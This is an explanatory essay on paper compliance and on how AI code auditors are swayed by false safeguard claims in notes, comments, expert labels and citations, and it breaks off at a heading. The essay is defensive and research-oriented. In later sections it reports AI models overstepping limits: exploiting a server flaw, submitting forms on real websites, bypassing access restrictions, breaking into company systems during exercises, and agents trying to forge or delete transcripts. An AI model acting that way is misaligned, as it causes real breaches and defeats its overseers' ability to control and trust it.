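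The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation of paper compliance that doesn't depend on dishonesty. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following the formal rules closely could interfere with the actual work, so organisations keep the two loosely connected, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection and rely on mutual confidence instead, which is a concern for auditors.

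James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) tested the idea in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, using large US companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Investors tend to welcome such announcements, so a company can get some of the benefit without buying anything. Some companies didn't carry out their plans. This was more likely where top executives had more power over the board, and where powerful people in the company had reason to know, from experience or contacts, that a company could announce a plan without following through. The study supports the idea, but because share buybacks aren't safeguards, it doesn't show how often security policies go unused.

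The theory fits some of the disasters better than others. The Nimrod safety case is the closest match, because new regulations in 2002 required one and the work became what Haddon-Cave called a "tick-box" exercise. The US defence contractors who promised to meet 110 security requirements, with nobody checking, had a similar incentive. Equifax's practice fell short of its policy, but that alone doesn't show that it wrote the policy for appearances. GitLab doesn't fit at all, because its engineers needed working backups for their own use. An auditor who looks only for organisations that are trying to impress someone would have missed the problem at GitLab.

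Documents still have value, and a well-documented safeguard is not more suspicious than an undocumented one. In his speech, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, because they give engineers a structure for analysing risks. He recommended that the military write them in-house, keep them short, give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also cites an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which senior executives said they had been surprised at how valuable employees' contributions to safety cases were.

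GitLab's accident supports the same view, since poor documentation contributed to it. The engineer was puzzled because a copying tool produced no output and seemed to have failed. The tool was waiting for the main server, as it normally does, but neither GitLab's internal guides nor the tool's official manual explained this clearly. A better explanation in the guide might have prevented the deletion.

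Whether a document stays accurate seems to depend on whether anyone uses it while doing the work. Engineers who follow a guide every week find its mistakes and correct them, while a safety case kept on a single terminal can stay wrong for years. An AI auditor can often tell from a file's history whether people use it. Small corrections by several people suggest they do, though a document that one consultant uploaded and nobody has edited since might still be accurate.

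Auditors can make paper compliance worse if they check only documents. A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that safety auditors had "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening in practice. He added that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, describes a related problem in which a safety case states that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a hazard log, where the details are less straightforward. A language model can easily follow hundreds of such references, so it could do this check better than a human team.

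### Warning signs

These cases show how a false claim can arise and survive, but not how often that happens. They come from investigations held after disasters, and safeguards that work don't prompt public inquiries. Estimating the chance that an ordinary claim is false requires a sample of ordinary claims. An AI auditor that treated the Nimrod case as typical would probably raise far too many false alarms.

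The same problem affects any list of warning signs drawn from disasters. Many true claims also lack a date, and the inquiries didn't count how many. The signs in the table are reasons to ask for something specific, not findings in themselves. They also miss some cases. A forged bank statement can have a date, an owner and an exact balance, so only its route to the auditor might reveal the forgery. The Nimrod's safety case recorded its unfinished work, but the people who signed it off failed to read it.

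| Warning sign | How it can hide a missing safeguard | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date or owner | Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups | A small team shares the job informally | The date of the last successful run, and who gets the alert when one fails |
| Identical wording across documents | Writers may have copied one claim without checking it, as critics alleged of reports obtained through Delve | A shared template | Details that ought to differ, such as systems, risks and test results |
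| No recorded exceptions | A broken monitor, like the one at Equifax, raises no alerts | The safeguard is new, or nothing has gone wrong | A harmless test that should trigger an alert |
| Scope wider than the evidence | GitLab took disk snapshots of its file servers but not its database servers | Someone simplified a summary | A list of everything in scope, matched against what the safeguard covers |
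| A reassuring summary above unfinished work | BAE left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open | The open items are minor | Every open item, with its severity |
| A description of normal use that no user has confirmed | The Nimrod's duct was hot throughout flights, not only at engine start | The writer has used the system | An operator's account, or records of use |
| All evidence arrives through the party making the claim | EY received Wirecard's confirmations through the trustee | Confidentiality rules | Direct contact with the original source |

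## What language models do when told that a check exists

EY accepted letters about a bank balance, and the Nimrod's analysts relied on a fire suppression system that nobody had installed. An AI auditor can make the same mistake by trusting a single sentence in a file. Researchers can measure how often this happens by showing a model the same code repeatedly and changing only that sentence. Their results seem to conflict at first, partly because they tested different kinds of sentence.

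### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. They used PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions from real projects. Each function comes in a vulnerable version and a patched version, so a good auditor should flag the first and clear the second. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs, using eleven model configurations from four vendors. Their main results come from 187 pairs with faults such as reading outside the bounds of an array.

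Liu and Gao asked models to audit the same functions under six conditions that differed only in the notes from their analyser. These notes could include a list of guards that protect a risky operation or a warning that a guard is missing.

| Notes shown to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All the analyser's true notes | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the patch affects | 189 |
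| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance: the missing check exists | 83 (vulnerable only) |
| False alarm: the check that protects the code is missing | 97 (patched only) |

A careful reader could refute the false notes from the function alone. For example, one cited line 12 as the check on an array index, but that line contained only a return statement.

Any note, true or false, draws attention to an operation. Liu and Gao therefore compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function, so that the notes differed only in whether they were true.

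Showing models all of the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in both configurations tested this way, which could easily be chance. Showing only the notes about operations that the patch affects raised the accuracy of one model, deepseek-chat, by six points, but this could also be chance.

False assurances did more harm, reducing the share of 83 vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat flagged from 75% with true notes to 64%. With false assurances, it missed ten functions that it had caught with true notes and caught one that it had missed.

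False alarms made deepseek-chat more likely, not less, to clear patched functions correctly. On 67 such functions, its accuracy rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms. It correctly cleared eight more functions and got none newly wrong. Its answers suggest that this happened because it typically looked at the operation named in the alarm, found the guard and concluded that the alarm was mistaken.

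### Failing to look or failing to see

Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances. Liu and Gao counted disputes by searching for certain phrases, so the true rates are probably higher. Two AI annotators labelled a sample of the DeepSeek models' answers and estimated that the models rejected 70–81% of false alarms and 43–50% of false assurances. One model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

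Deepseek-chat could recognise most false assurances when asked to check them, but during an ordinary audit it often didn't check them. To test whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, Liu and Gao gave the model the same notes in a separate task and asked it only to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly rejected just 2% of the true statements that a guard existed.

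An earlier test by Liu and Gao supports this explanation. They had deepseek-chat reason step by step about small Python programs, checked 337 of its statements about the programs' structure, and found no errors. Reading code accurately is not enough if the model doesn't go back to the relevant line.

But effort explains only part of the difference. When asked to check, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim in 48 of 57 patched functions, but in only 36 of the 57 matching vulnerable ones. An auditor can disprove "there is no check" by finding one, but may have to read every path to disprove "there is a check". The model also rejected 45% of true alarms, so some of its apparent care with false alarms may have been a general tendency to doubt alarms.

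The experiment's instructions may also have encouraged deference by telling the model that the analysis "is exact for this function's code". An auditor given that assurance has some reason to accept the notes, even if a quick look would refute them. A comment from an unknown programmer might have had less influence.

### Measuring deference in both directions

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of deference, because models differ in how readily they flag code. If a model flags 98% of functions as vulnerable whatever the notes contain, a false alarm can raise that rate by at most two points. The model will look resistant to false alarms even if it never checks them.

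Liu and Gao therefore measure how far each false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift: *S* = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions
- alarm shift: *L* = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched functions
- asymmetry: *A* = *S* − *L*

*A* is positive when false assurances shift verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do, and zero when the two shifts are equal.

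For deepseek-chat, the share of vulnerable functions called safe rose from 25% to 36%, so *S* is 0.11. The share of patched functions called vulnerable fell from 33% to 21%, so *L* is −0.12. The asymmetry *A* is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. This slightly overstates the effect because *S* counts every missed vulnerability as a "safe" verdict, and deepseek-chat gave no verdict on two of the ten functions it newly missed. Leaving those two out of *S* reduces *A* to about 0.20.

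Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from their first four configurations, so they tested it on seven more models, writing down their prediction and analysis beforehand. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven. For four of the seven, false assurances significantly lowered detection of real vulnerabilities, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

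Kimi-k2.6 was the exception. It called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much. No outside party recorded the date of the prediction, so readers have to take Liu and Gao's word that it came first.

The effect also varied between sets of functions. False assurances made no real difference to qwen-plus on the original pairs, but they cut its detection rate from 89% to 78% on new ones. deepseek-chat's rate fell by only six percentage points on the new pairs, which could be chance. When Liu and Gao combined all the pairs tested on each model, both models' rates fell by about eight points. Liu and Gao also tried several remedies, with mixed results.

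All these audits covered single functions, and in most of them the model didn't use extended reasoning. An AI reviewer that can search a whole repository might check more of what it reads, but it would also encounter more claims that it can't check.

### Authors, task wording and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, studied statements that don't describe any particular line of code. They tested eight models on PrimeVul and on vulnerable Python and Java code, and changed one of three things around the code:

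- the author, who was either a principal security engineer or a new junior developer in one version of the test
- the wording of the task, which stressed either the cost of false alarms or the cost of missing a vulnerability
- the result of an earlier automated analysis, which had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE"

The researchers compared detection under the reassuring and alarming versions of each cue. As a share of the model's normal detection rate, the difference averaged 33% for task wording, 24% for an earlier verdict and 18% for the author.

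These cues mainly changed how willing the models were to flag code. For example, Llama 3.3's detection rate for vulnerable C and C++ functions was 41 percentage points higher when the earlier verdict was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE", but its false positive rate on patched functions was also 45 points higher. Across all models and cues, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false positives.

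This pattern is less informative than it looks, because the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. PrimeVul has equal numbers of each, and only about half of the functions that the models flagged were vulnerable. Anything that made them flag more code would therefore have raised both rates together. The result does show that the cues did not help the models distinguish the two.

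A reviewer might reasonably use such cues, since new developers may make more mistakes and an earlier scan may have found something real. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models weren't using the cue as a reason to inspect the code more carefully. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 flagged a vulnerable function only after being told that a security expert had written it. It identified the actual fault in two, was partly right in two more and gave a clearly wrong reason in the other five. These explanations are better evidence of a shortcut than the change in verdicts alone.

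GPT-5.2 also responded to the expert author in the opposite way to what one might expect. It reacted similarly to "VULNERABLE" verdicts, with a detection rate about nine points lower than without a cue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed unaffected by the author's seniority on average, but only because 12 verdicts changed in one direction and 15 in the other. A reviewer's average change can therefore be near zero even when its verdicts depend on who wrote the code.

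The wording of an earlier result mattered too. An earlier result of "SAFE" reduced Claude's detection by 12 points, while a note that the code had passed pre-merge security checks reduced it by two.

### Misleading comments that made little difference

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, and tested eight models on versions with different comments. Some comments falsely stated that a security team had approved the code, or that an outside control such as an API gateway had already checked the input. This resembles the claim in the download case.

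The comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with the misleading ones. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate rose from 89% to 93%. Thornton suggests that models may have learned some scepticism from training on real code, where comments often disagree with what the program does.

Thornton's test could have missed a modest effect, though. The commercial models changed their result on at most eight programs each. Even if comments had made a model miss five more vulnerabilities out of 100 and catch no new ones, the p-value would have been about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The less accurate open-weight models changed more often. Llama 3.3 missed vulnerabilities in 12 programs where it had caught them before, and caught them in 11 where it had missed them. Thornton ran each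 test once, so it is unclear how many of these changes came from the comments rather than ordinary variation between runs.

He also scored answers by keyword search and included no patched programs. A model that called every program vulnerable could therefore have scored well, and a comment would have been unlikely to change its answer.

### Why the three studies differ

| | Liu and Gao | Shahriar and colleagues | Thornton |
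|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Tool notes about specific operations | Author, task wording or earlier verdict | Comments about the code, past reviews or outside controls |
| Could the code refute it? | Yes | Only through a full review | Sometimes |
| Code | Real functions, vulnerable and patched | Real functions; patched versions only in C and C++ | Short written examples, all vulnerable |
| Main result | False assurances mislead more than false alarms | Cues change willingness to flag | No significant effect |

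The choice of models can't explain all of this. Shahriar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, and so did Thornton. An earlier verdict changed Llama's detection by up to 41 points, while Thornton's comments changed it by one point.

The difficulty of the faults probably explains some of the difference. Without notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the vulnerable functions in Liu and Gao's study, while Thornton's DeepSeek model found 89% of his. A comment should have less effect on a model that recognises an obvious fault. Shahriar and colleagues also found a larger effect for harder faults. Earlier verdicts changed detection by about 17 points for faults that require reasoning about the program's state, but by about 10 for faults with a familiar pattern. Missing permission checks, as in the download case, may be closer to the harder group, because the handler looks normal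 if a gateway does the checking.

How specific the claim is also matters. If a statement changed only a model's general willingness to flag code, alarms and assurances should have moved verdicts about equally, but Liu and Gao found an asymmetry. A model given a label such as "VULNERABLE" has nothing specific to look for, whereas a model told that one array index has no lower bound can check a particular line and may find the bound there. This could explain why alarms backfired in Liu and Gao's study but often led models to flag code in the other study.

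The source of the claim may also have mattered. Liu and Gao vouched for the notes in their instructions, while Thornton put his claims in code comments and left the model to decide how far to trust them. Testing this would require showing a model the same claim about the same function once as a comment and once as a tool report, which none of the three studies did. These averages can understate the harm done by people who try to deceive an AI reviewer.

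### When the auditor sees only reports

The models in Liu and Gao's study could check alarms by reading the code. An auditor who has only other people's reports can't do that, and *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) found that false alarms are much more persuasive in that situation.

He simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents, each working for a different company, handled the same order one after another. He planted a fault at one of the first five steps and asked a separate AI auditor to identify that step. Each agent reported its observations and, if it had noticed a problem, the step it suspected.

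In one version, no agent named the right step in almost 60% of cases. In those cases, the auditor found the right step only 4.1% of the time when it read the reports, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five steps and 60.3% when it read the original documents. When it read the reports, the auditor mostly chose from the steps the agents had named.

Arslan then deleted the line containing each agent's suspicion and left its observations in place. The auditor's accuracy rose to 45% in cases where no agent had named the right step, but fell from 71% to 56% where one had. On these figures, removing the suspicions helps if the agents miss the right step in more than about 26% of cases. In a second test, on software delivery, Arslan found no clear harm from removing correct suspicions, so this threshold depends on the kind of work.

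The auditor also accepted many false alarms. When an agent reported a fault in an order that had none, the auditor blamed an innocent company 34% of the time in one version of the supply chain and 63% in the other. Liu and Gao's finding that models check alarms may therefore hold only when the models can inspect the evidence. In the download case, the reviewer cannot inspect the gateway's rules, so it is in much the same position as Arslan's auditor. It might repeat "the gateway has no clinic check" as readily as it repeats the architecture note.

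### Experts and citations

Safeguard claims often come with a name, a job title or a reference. Studies using exam questions and factual claims suggest that these details can affect a model's answer even when they add no reasoning.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line stating which answer a person preferred, and varied only that person's expertise. The models generally deferred more to people with more expertise. For example, a small DeepSeek model answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without the added line. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by two points when it came from a first-year medical student and by 36 points when it came from a qualified physician. The model also became more confident after the physician's suggestion.

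Deferring to a physician can be reasonable. The model's accuracy rose to 92% when the physician was right and fell to 19% when the physician was wrong. If a physician's mistakes were spread evenly across the questions, deferring would improve the model's accuracy as long as the physician was right more than about 48% of the time. But the model has only the word "physician" to judge by, just as a code reviewer may have only a job title in a comment.

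Mammen and colleagues report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as other models. But they read each model's preferred option directly, without letting it write out any reasoning first, so their test doesn't show how reasoning models behave in normal use.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a set of about 220,000 prompts that pair true and false claims with real and invented citations. Across seven models, adding either kind of citation increased errors on average. The worst combination was a true claim with an invented citation, which raised the error rate by 3 to 22 points compared with true claims without a citation.

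Deference alone doesn't explain this, because a model that trusted the citation should have accepted the true claim. In three of the models, invented citations also reduced errors on false claims, so a citation may have made those models more doubtful of everything. In three others, errors rose on both true and false claims. An organisation can't assume that its AI auditor will react to a citation as another model does.

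In Khurana and colleagues' study, the prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference, although a person's rank did in Mammen and colleagues' study. This may be because Mammen and colleagues' prompts gave only the source's rank, while a journal's name was just one detail in a citation. Khurana and colleagues tested factual claims, not safeguards, so their result doesn't show that a reviewer would treat a certificate from an unknown assessor like one from a large accounting firm.

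### What happens inside small models

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) studied three small models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, to find the point at which an expert's suggestion overrides a model's own answer. On medical questions that the models had answered correctly without help, a wrong suggestion from a physician reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%.

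A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's answer from its internal activity at each layer. For questions where the physician's suggestion had changed the answer of one model, Gemma-2-9B, the probes identified the correct option more than 90% of the time until a late layer, after which their accuracy fell to about 5%. Random guessing would have given 25%, so the suggested answer had apparently replaced the correct one.

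Joswin and colleagues call this "erasure", which may be too strong. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B's written reasoning about a patient with diabetes was correct both with and without the physician's suggestion, so some of the right information had clearly survived. With the suggestion, though, the model chose an option that contradicted that reasoning.

A similar thing may happen in code review. In an early trial, Liu and Gao saw deepseek-chat abandon several of its own correct judgements in favour of a note. A model can therefore examine the code and still reach the wrong verdict, so a person checking an AI audit should make sure that the verdict follows from the analysis above it. The probes covered only small models answering exam questions, so the same mechanism may not operate in a large code reviewer.

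### Explanations that leave out the cue

An auditor's written reasons may not show that a claim affected its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. They attached a label to each answer, such as its date or its author's education, and then swapped the labels. An unbiased judge would make the same choice both times.

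Many of the models used as judges didn't mention the labels that influenced their choices. On factual questions, GPT-4o was 30 points more likely to choose an answer when it was labelled as recent instead of old, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Attributing an answer to an expert instead of an unknown source gave it an 18-point advantage, and the explanations didn't mention the source either. Labels for gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect on the models.

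Labels could still influence a model that mentioned them in its explanations. On factual questions, 46% of Gemma-3-27B's explanations mentioned the dates, yet the dates still shifted its choices by 37 points. On short stories, none of its explanations mentioned the dates, though they shifted its choices by 31 points. Marioriyad and colleagues used only 100 pairs of answers from each dataset, but many of these shifts are probably too large to be due to chance.

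A model's answer sometimes shows that it relied on a claim. In Liu and Gao's study, models that accepted a false assurance often repeated it as fact. But if the reviewer of the download endpoint passes the change without mentioning the gateway, it may still have relied on the architecture note. Its operator can test this by running the same review several times with the note and several times without it, then comparing the verdicts.

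## Setting up an AI audit so that claims are tested

In Liu and Gao's tests, having the model check claims as a separate job before the audit worked better than telling it not to trust false ones. They tried two versions of that instruction, among eight ways of presenting their analyser's notes, and neither helped reliably. Their results support the procedure below, although nobody has tested all five steps together.

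1. List every safeguard claim in the material, with its source, and rewrite each one so that evidence could refute it.
2. Have a model judge the material without the claims, and save its verdict.
3. In a separate conversation, have a model check each claim against the material and mark it as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
4. Give the auditor the material together with the results, including the refuted claims, labelled as refuted.
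5. Have the auditor judge the whole of the material, then compare its verdict with the one from step 2.

### Eight ways to present the same notes

Liu and Gao wanted to present notes in a way that would protect a model from false assurances without losing the benefit of true notes. The table shows how each presentation they tried changed the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat caught when the notes contained false assurances. They tested the first four on 83 functions from their main experiment and the other four on a separate development set.

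| Presentation | What changed | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Holds here" became "to verify: the tool reports" | +18 |
| Quote first | The model had to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 |
| Alarms only | The notes contained no assurances | None |
| Source shown | The text of each cited line appeared beside the note | None |
| Check and show | A separate call checked each claim, and the auditor saw which ones the code contradicted | +13 |
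| Check and withhold | The same check, but the auditor never saw the refuted claims | +6 |
| Judge first | The model audited without notes, then reconsidered with them | +5 |
| Judge first, then check and show | Both of the above | +6 |

Rewording raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first test, with 16 functions gained and one lost. When Liu and Gao repeated the test on 66 vulnerable functions that they hadn't used before, the gain was only 8 points, with ten functions gained and five lost. If the new wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 30% of the time. Some of the original 18-point gain was probably luck, because they had picked the best of four presentations using the same 83 functions that they measured it on. False assurances also did less harm on the new functions, so there was less detection to recover.

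The researchers then ran a stricter test. They chose "check and show" on the development set, fixed their hypotheses, and ran it once on 300 unseen pairs. Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), as it caught 23 functions it had missed before and missed six it had caught. Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). When the notes were true, its detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by 5 percentage points, which could also be chance. A separate check is therefore the best-supported remedy so far, but an organisation can't assume that it will work for its own model.

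The failure of "source shown" is surprising because the model was shown the contradicting line but didn't use it until someone told it to check.

### What the checking step involves

In Liu and Gao's version, the checking model receives the code and a numbered list of claims. It must judge each claim from the code alone and quote the lines that settle it, but it is not asked whether the code is vulnerable. It labels each claim "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear", which correspond closely to supported, contradicted and undecidable.

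The checker also makes mistakes. When deepseek-chat checked false assurances, it confirmed 10% of them and called another 14% unclear. A false claim labeled "confirmed" may well be more persuasive than it was unlabeled. A simple program can at least verify that every quoted line exists in the file, and a person or a different model can recheck any confirmed assurance that the final verdict depends on.

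Because deepseek-chat also tends to reject true alarms, an auditor that ignores every refuted alarm would miss real warnings. It should treat an alarm as refuted only if the checker has quoted the specific guard reported missing.

The check doubles the number of calls to the model, although the extra call is short. That is a small burden for a patient-records service, but a team that reviews thousands of cosmetic changes a day might run the check only on changes that affect permissions, payments or personal data.

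### Why the first judgement needs its own conversation

True notes were measurably useful only with the "judge first" presentation, in which the model audits a function before receiving the notes. When deepseek-chat received all the true notes this way, its accuracy was 5 points higher than with the plain presentation (p = 0.023). But combining "judge first" with the separate check gained only 6 points against false assurances, less than half of what the check gained alone.

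This may be because, in the combined version, Liu and Gao told the model to keep its earlier verdict unless a note it had confirmed gave it a concrete reason to change. Deepseek-chat often misses vulnerabilities when it has no notes, so this instruction would have preserved many wrong verdicts of "safe".

The procedure above therefore hides the first judgement from the final auditor and uses it only for comparison. If the verdict is "vulnerable" without the claims and "safe" with them, a claim probably changed the verdict. Liu and Gao didn't test this arrangement, which is an inference from their results.

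The auditor must also look beyond the list of claims. In an early trial on 30 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When Liu and Gao turned the notes into a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. The sample is small, but the risk makes sense, because a vulnerability that no claim mentions won't be on the list.

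### Why deleting the claims is a poor remedy

Stripping out all comments and notes to keep false claims from misleading auditors could make detection worse. Liu and Gao tested something close to this with their "alarms only" presentation, which deletes the assurances. Deleting them didn't help when they were false, and it lowered deepseek-chat's detection by 10 points when they were true. Perhaps a list of the checks that exist helps a model notice the one that is missing.

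Deliberate attacks are a better reason to delete the claims. Liu and Gao cite the ALIBI study, which found that separating unverifiable comments from code protected AI detectors better than telling the detectors to distrust the comments. Step 2 of the procedure gives the auditor that protection, and step 3 reintroduces the claims under controlled conditions.

Deleting the claim is especially unhelpful when the safeguard is outside the code under review. Without the architecture note, the reviewer of the download endpoint would see a handler with no permission check and report a vulnerability. If the gateway works, that report would be a false alarm. The reviewer would also have lost its only hint about which team to ask.

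### When the material can't settle the claim

Claims about other systems are harder to check than Liu and Gao's false notes, which could be disproved from the code. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows what safeguards exist outside it. If the check comes back "unclear" for that reason, the auditor needs new evidence, because more thinking won't help.

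An AI auditor can ask the safeguard's owner for the running configuration or the logs. For logs of AI agents, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes storing a hash of each important record outside the systems that agents can reach, though the paper doesn't test this design. Investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete transcripts. If a record matches its stored hash, nobody has changed it since the hash was stored, but it may have been false from the start.

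An ordinary program should check the parts of a claim that have an exact answer. For example, a short script can list every route in the gateway's configuration that lacks an ownership rule, and it will return the same list every time. A model is more useful for deciding what the script should look for and for interpreting odd cases.

The owner can also run a test that the auditor has designed. This is weaker evidence than a test the auditor runs, because the owner could be careless or edit the results. The auditor can reduce that risk by putting a new random code in each test request and asking for the log entries that contain those codes.

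### An automated audit of 3,497 requirements

An auditor that looks for proof and finds none can make a different mistake, as an experiment with the German security standard IT-Grundschutz shows. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes this method for securing organisations, along with a complete worked example about an invented manufacturer, RecPlast GmbH. The example includes the BSI's verdict on whether RecPlast meets each of 3,497 requirements. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) had language models search the company's documents and decide whether it met each requirement.

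| Verdict | BSI | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,854 | 1,212 | 249 |
| Partially | 166 | 389 | 709 |
| No | 97 | 1,634 | 2,143 |
| Dispensable | 380 | 262 | 396 |

GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, agreed with the BSI on only 32% of the requirements, followed by GPT-4o mini at 21% and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 19%. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%. Most of the errors were false alarms. The BSI marked only 97 requirements as unmet, so at least 1,537 of GPT-4.1's 1,634 "no" verdicts were wrong.

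Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but couldn't tell a document that mentions a safeguard from one that proves it is in place. That is a fair description of the result, but RecPlast doesn't exist, so the models had no running systems to inspect. The four labels also didn't include "the evidence doesn't settle this". When a model found a policy but no proof, it had to either accept the policy as sufficient or declare the safeguard missing, and these models mostly declared it missing. An auditor with a label for unsettled evidence could have reported many of those requirements as undecidable.

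The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer systems would probably score higher. But Muth and Margraf point out that real company documents are messier than the BSI's example.

Their study also suggests that an AI auditor could miss claims in step 1. Before checking requirements, the models had to list the company's assets, and none found more than 75 of the 134. In a real audit, the assets they missed would have been left out of every later step. The extra items they listed did appear in the company's documents, and an experienced auditor told the researchers that he would rather delete surplus items than miss one. It is also better to list too many claims than too few, because nobody checks a claim that isn't on the list. Muth and Margraf made a separate call for each kind of asset, and an auditor could similarly search comments, notes, tool reports and pull-request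 descriptions one at a time.

When the models listed connections between systems, they often invented plausible ones, such as a link between a web server and a particular type of database. An AI reviewer could likewise assume that the gateway compares clinics because a well-designed one would.

### Doubt is not permission to test

A reviewer that doubts the gateway could test it by requesting another clinic's file. If the gateway let the request through, the reviewer would hold a real patient's record, and the test would have caused the breach the safeguard was supposed to prevent. Even a refused request might lock an account or send the security team looking for an intruder.

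AI systems do sometimes take such steps without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
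- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

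An auditor with network access could easily try to get past a restriction, which is the most direct way to find out whether it works. The auditor needs permission from whoever owns the system, and the developer who requested the review usually can't give it. In the clinics' case, the hosting company owns the gateway and has already refused outside tests. Written permission should specify the system, the accounts, the exact requests and the time, and name a person to call if something goes wrong.

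Telling the reviewer to stay within those limits is not enough. The operator should also give it read-only access and no working credentials for the live service, so that a bad decision can't do much damage. If the reviewer finds a password in the repository, it should report the password without using it.

The operator also has to verify that a test environment is isolated from the outside world, because this too is a claim that a safeguard exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during exercises whose instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

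### What developers tell their models about unverified text

AI developers publish guidance on how their models should treat text from different sources. An organisation that uses one of these models as an auditor also gets whatever habits the guidance has produced in the model.

Under the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval, and should check consequential approvals against other information. If the developer's coding agent told an AI auditor that the hosting company had agreed to a live test, that would be such a report.

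OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, had much the same rule about instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Under the February 2025 version, models ignore untrusted data by default (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and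 found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The two companies broadly agree about commands hidden in documents, but a safeguard claim usually isn't a command. A model following either company's rule would not obey the line "reviewers must not report missing permission checks" merely because it appeared in an architecture note. But "The API gateway verifies the user and the clinic" contains no instruction, so a model can follow the rule by treating the sentence as information and still believe it.

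The honesty value is more relevant. An auditor that has read only the note and writes "the gateway checks permissions" is presenting a claim as its own knowledge. It would be accurate to write "according to the note, the gateway checks permissions, and nothing in the repository confirms it". But an auditor may write that and still pass the change, so the organisation setting up the audit has to decide what should happen when a claim remains unconfirmed.

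### Testing the auditor

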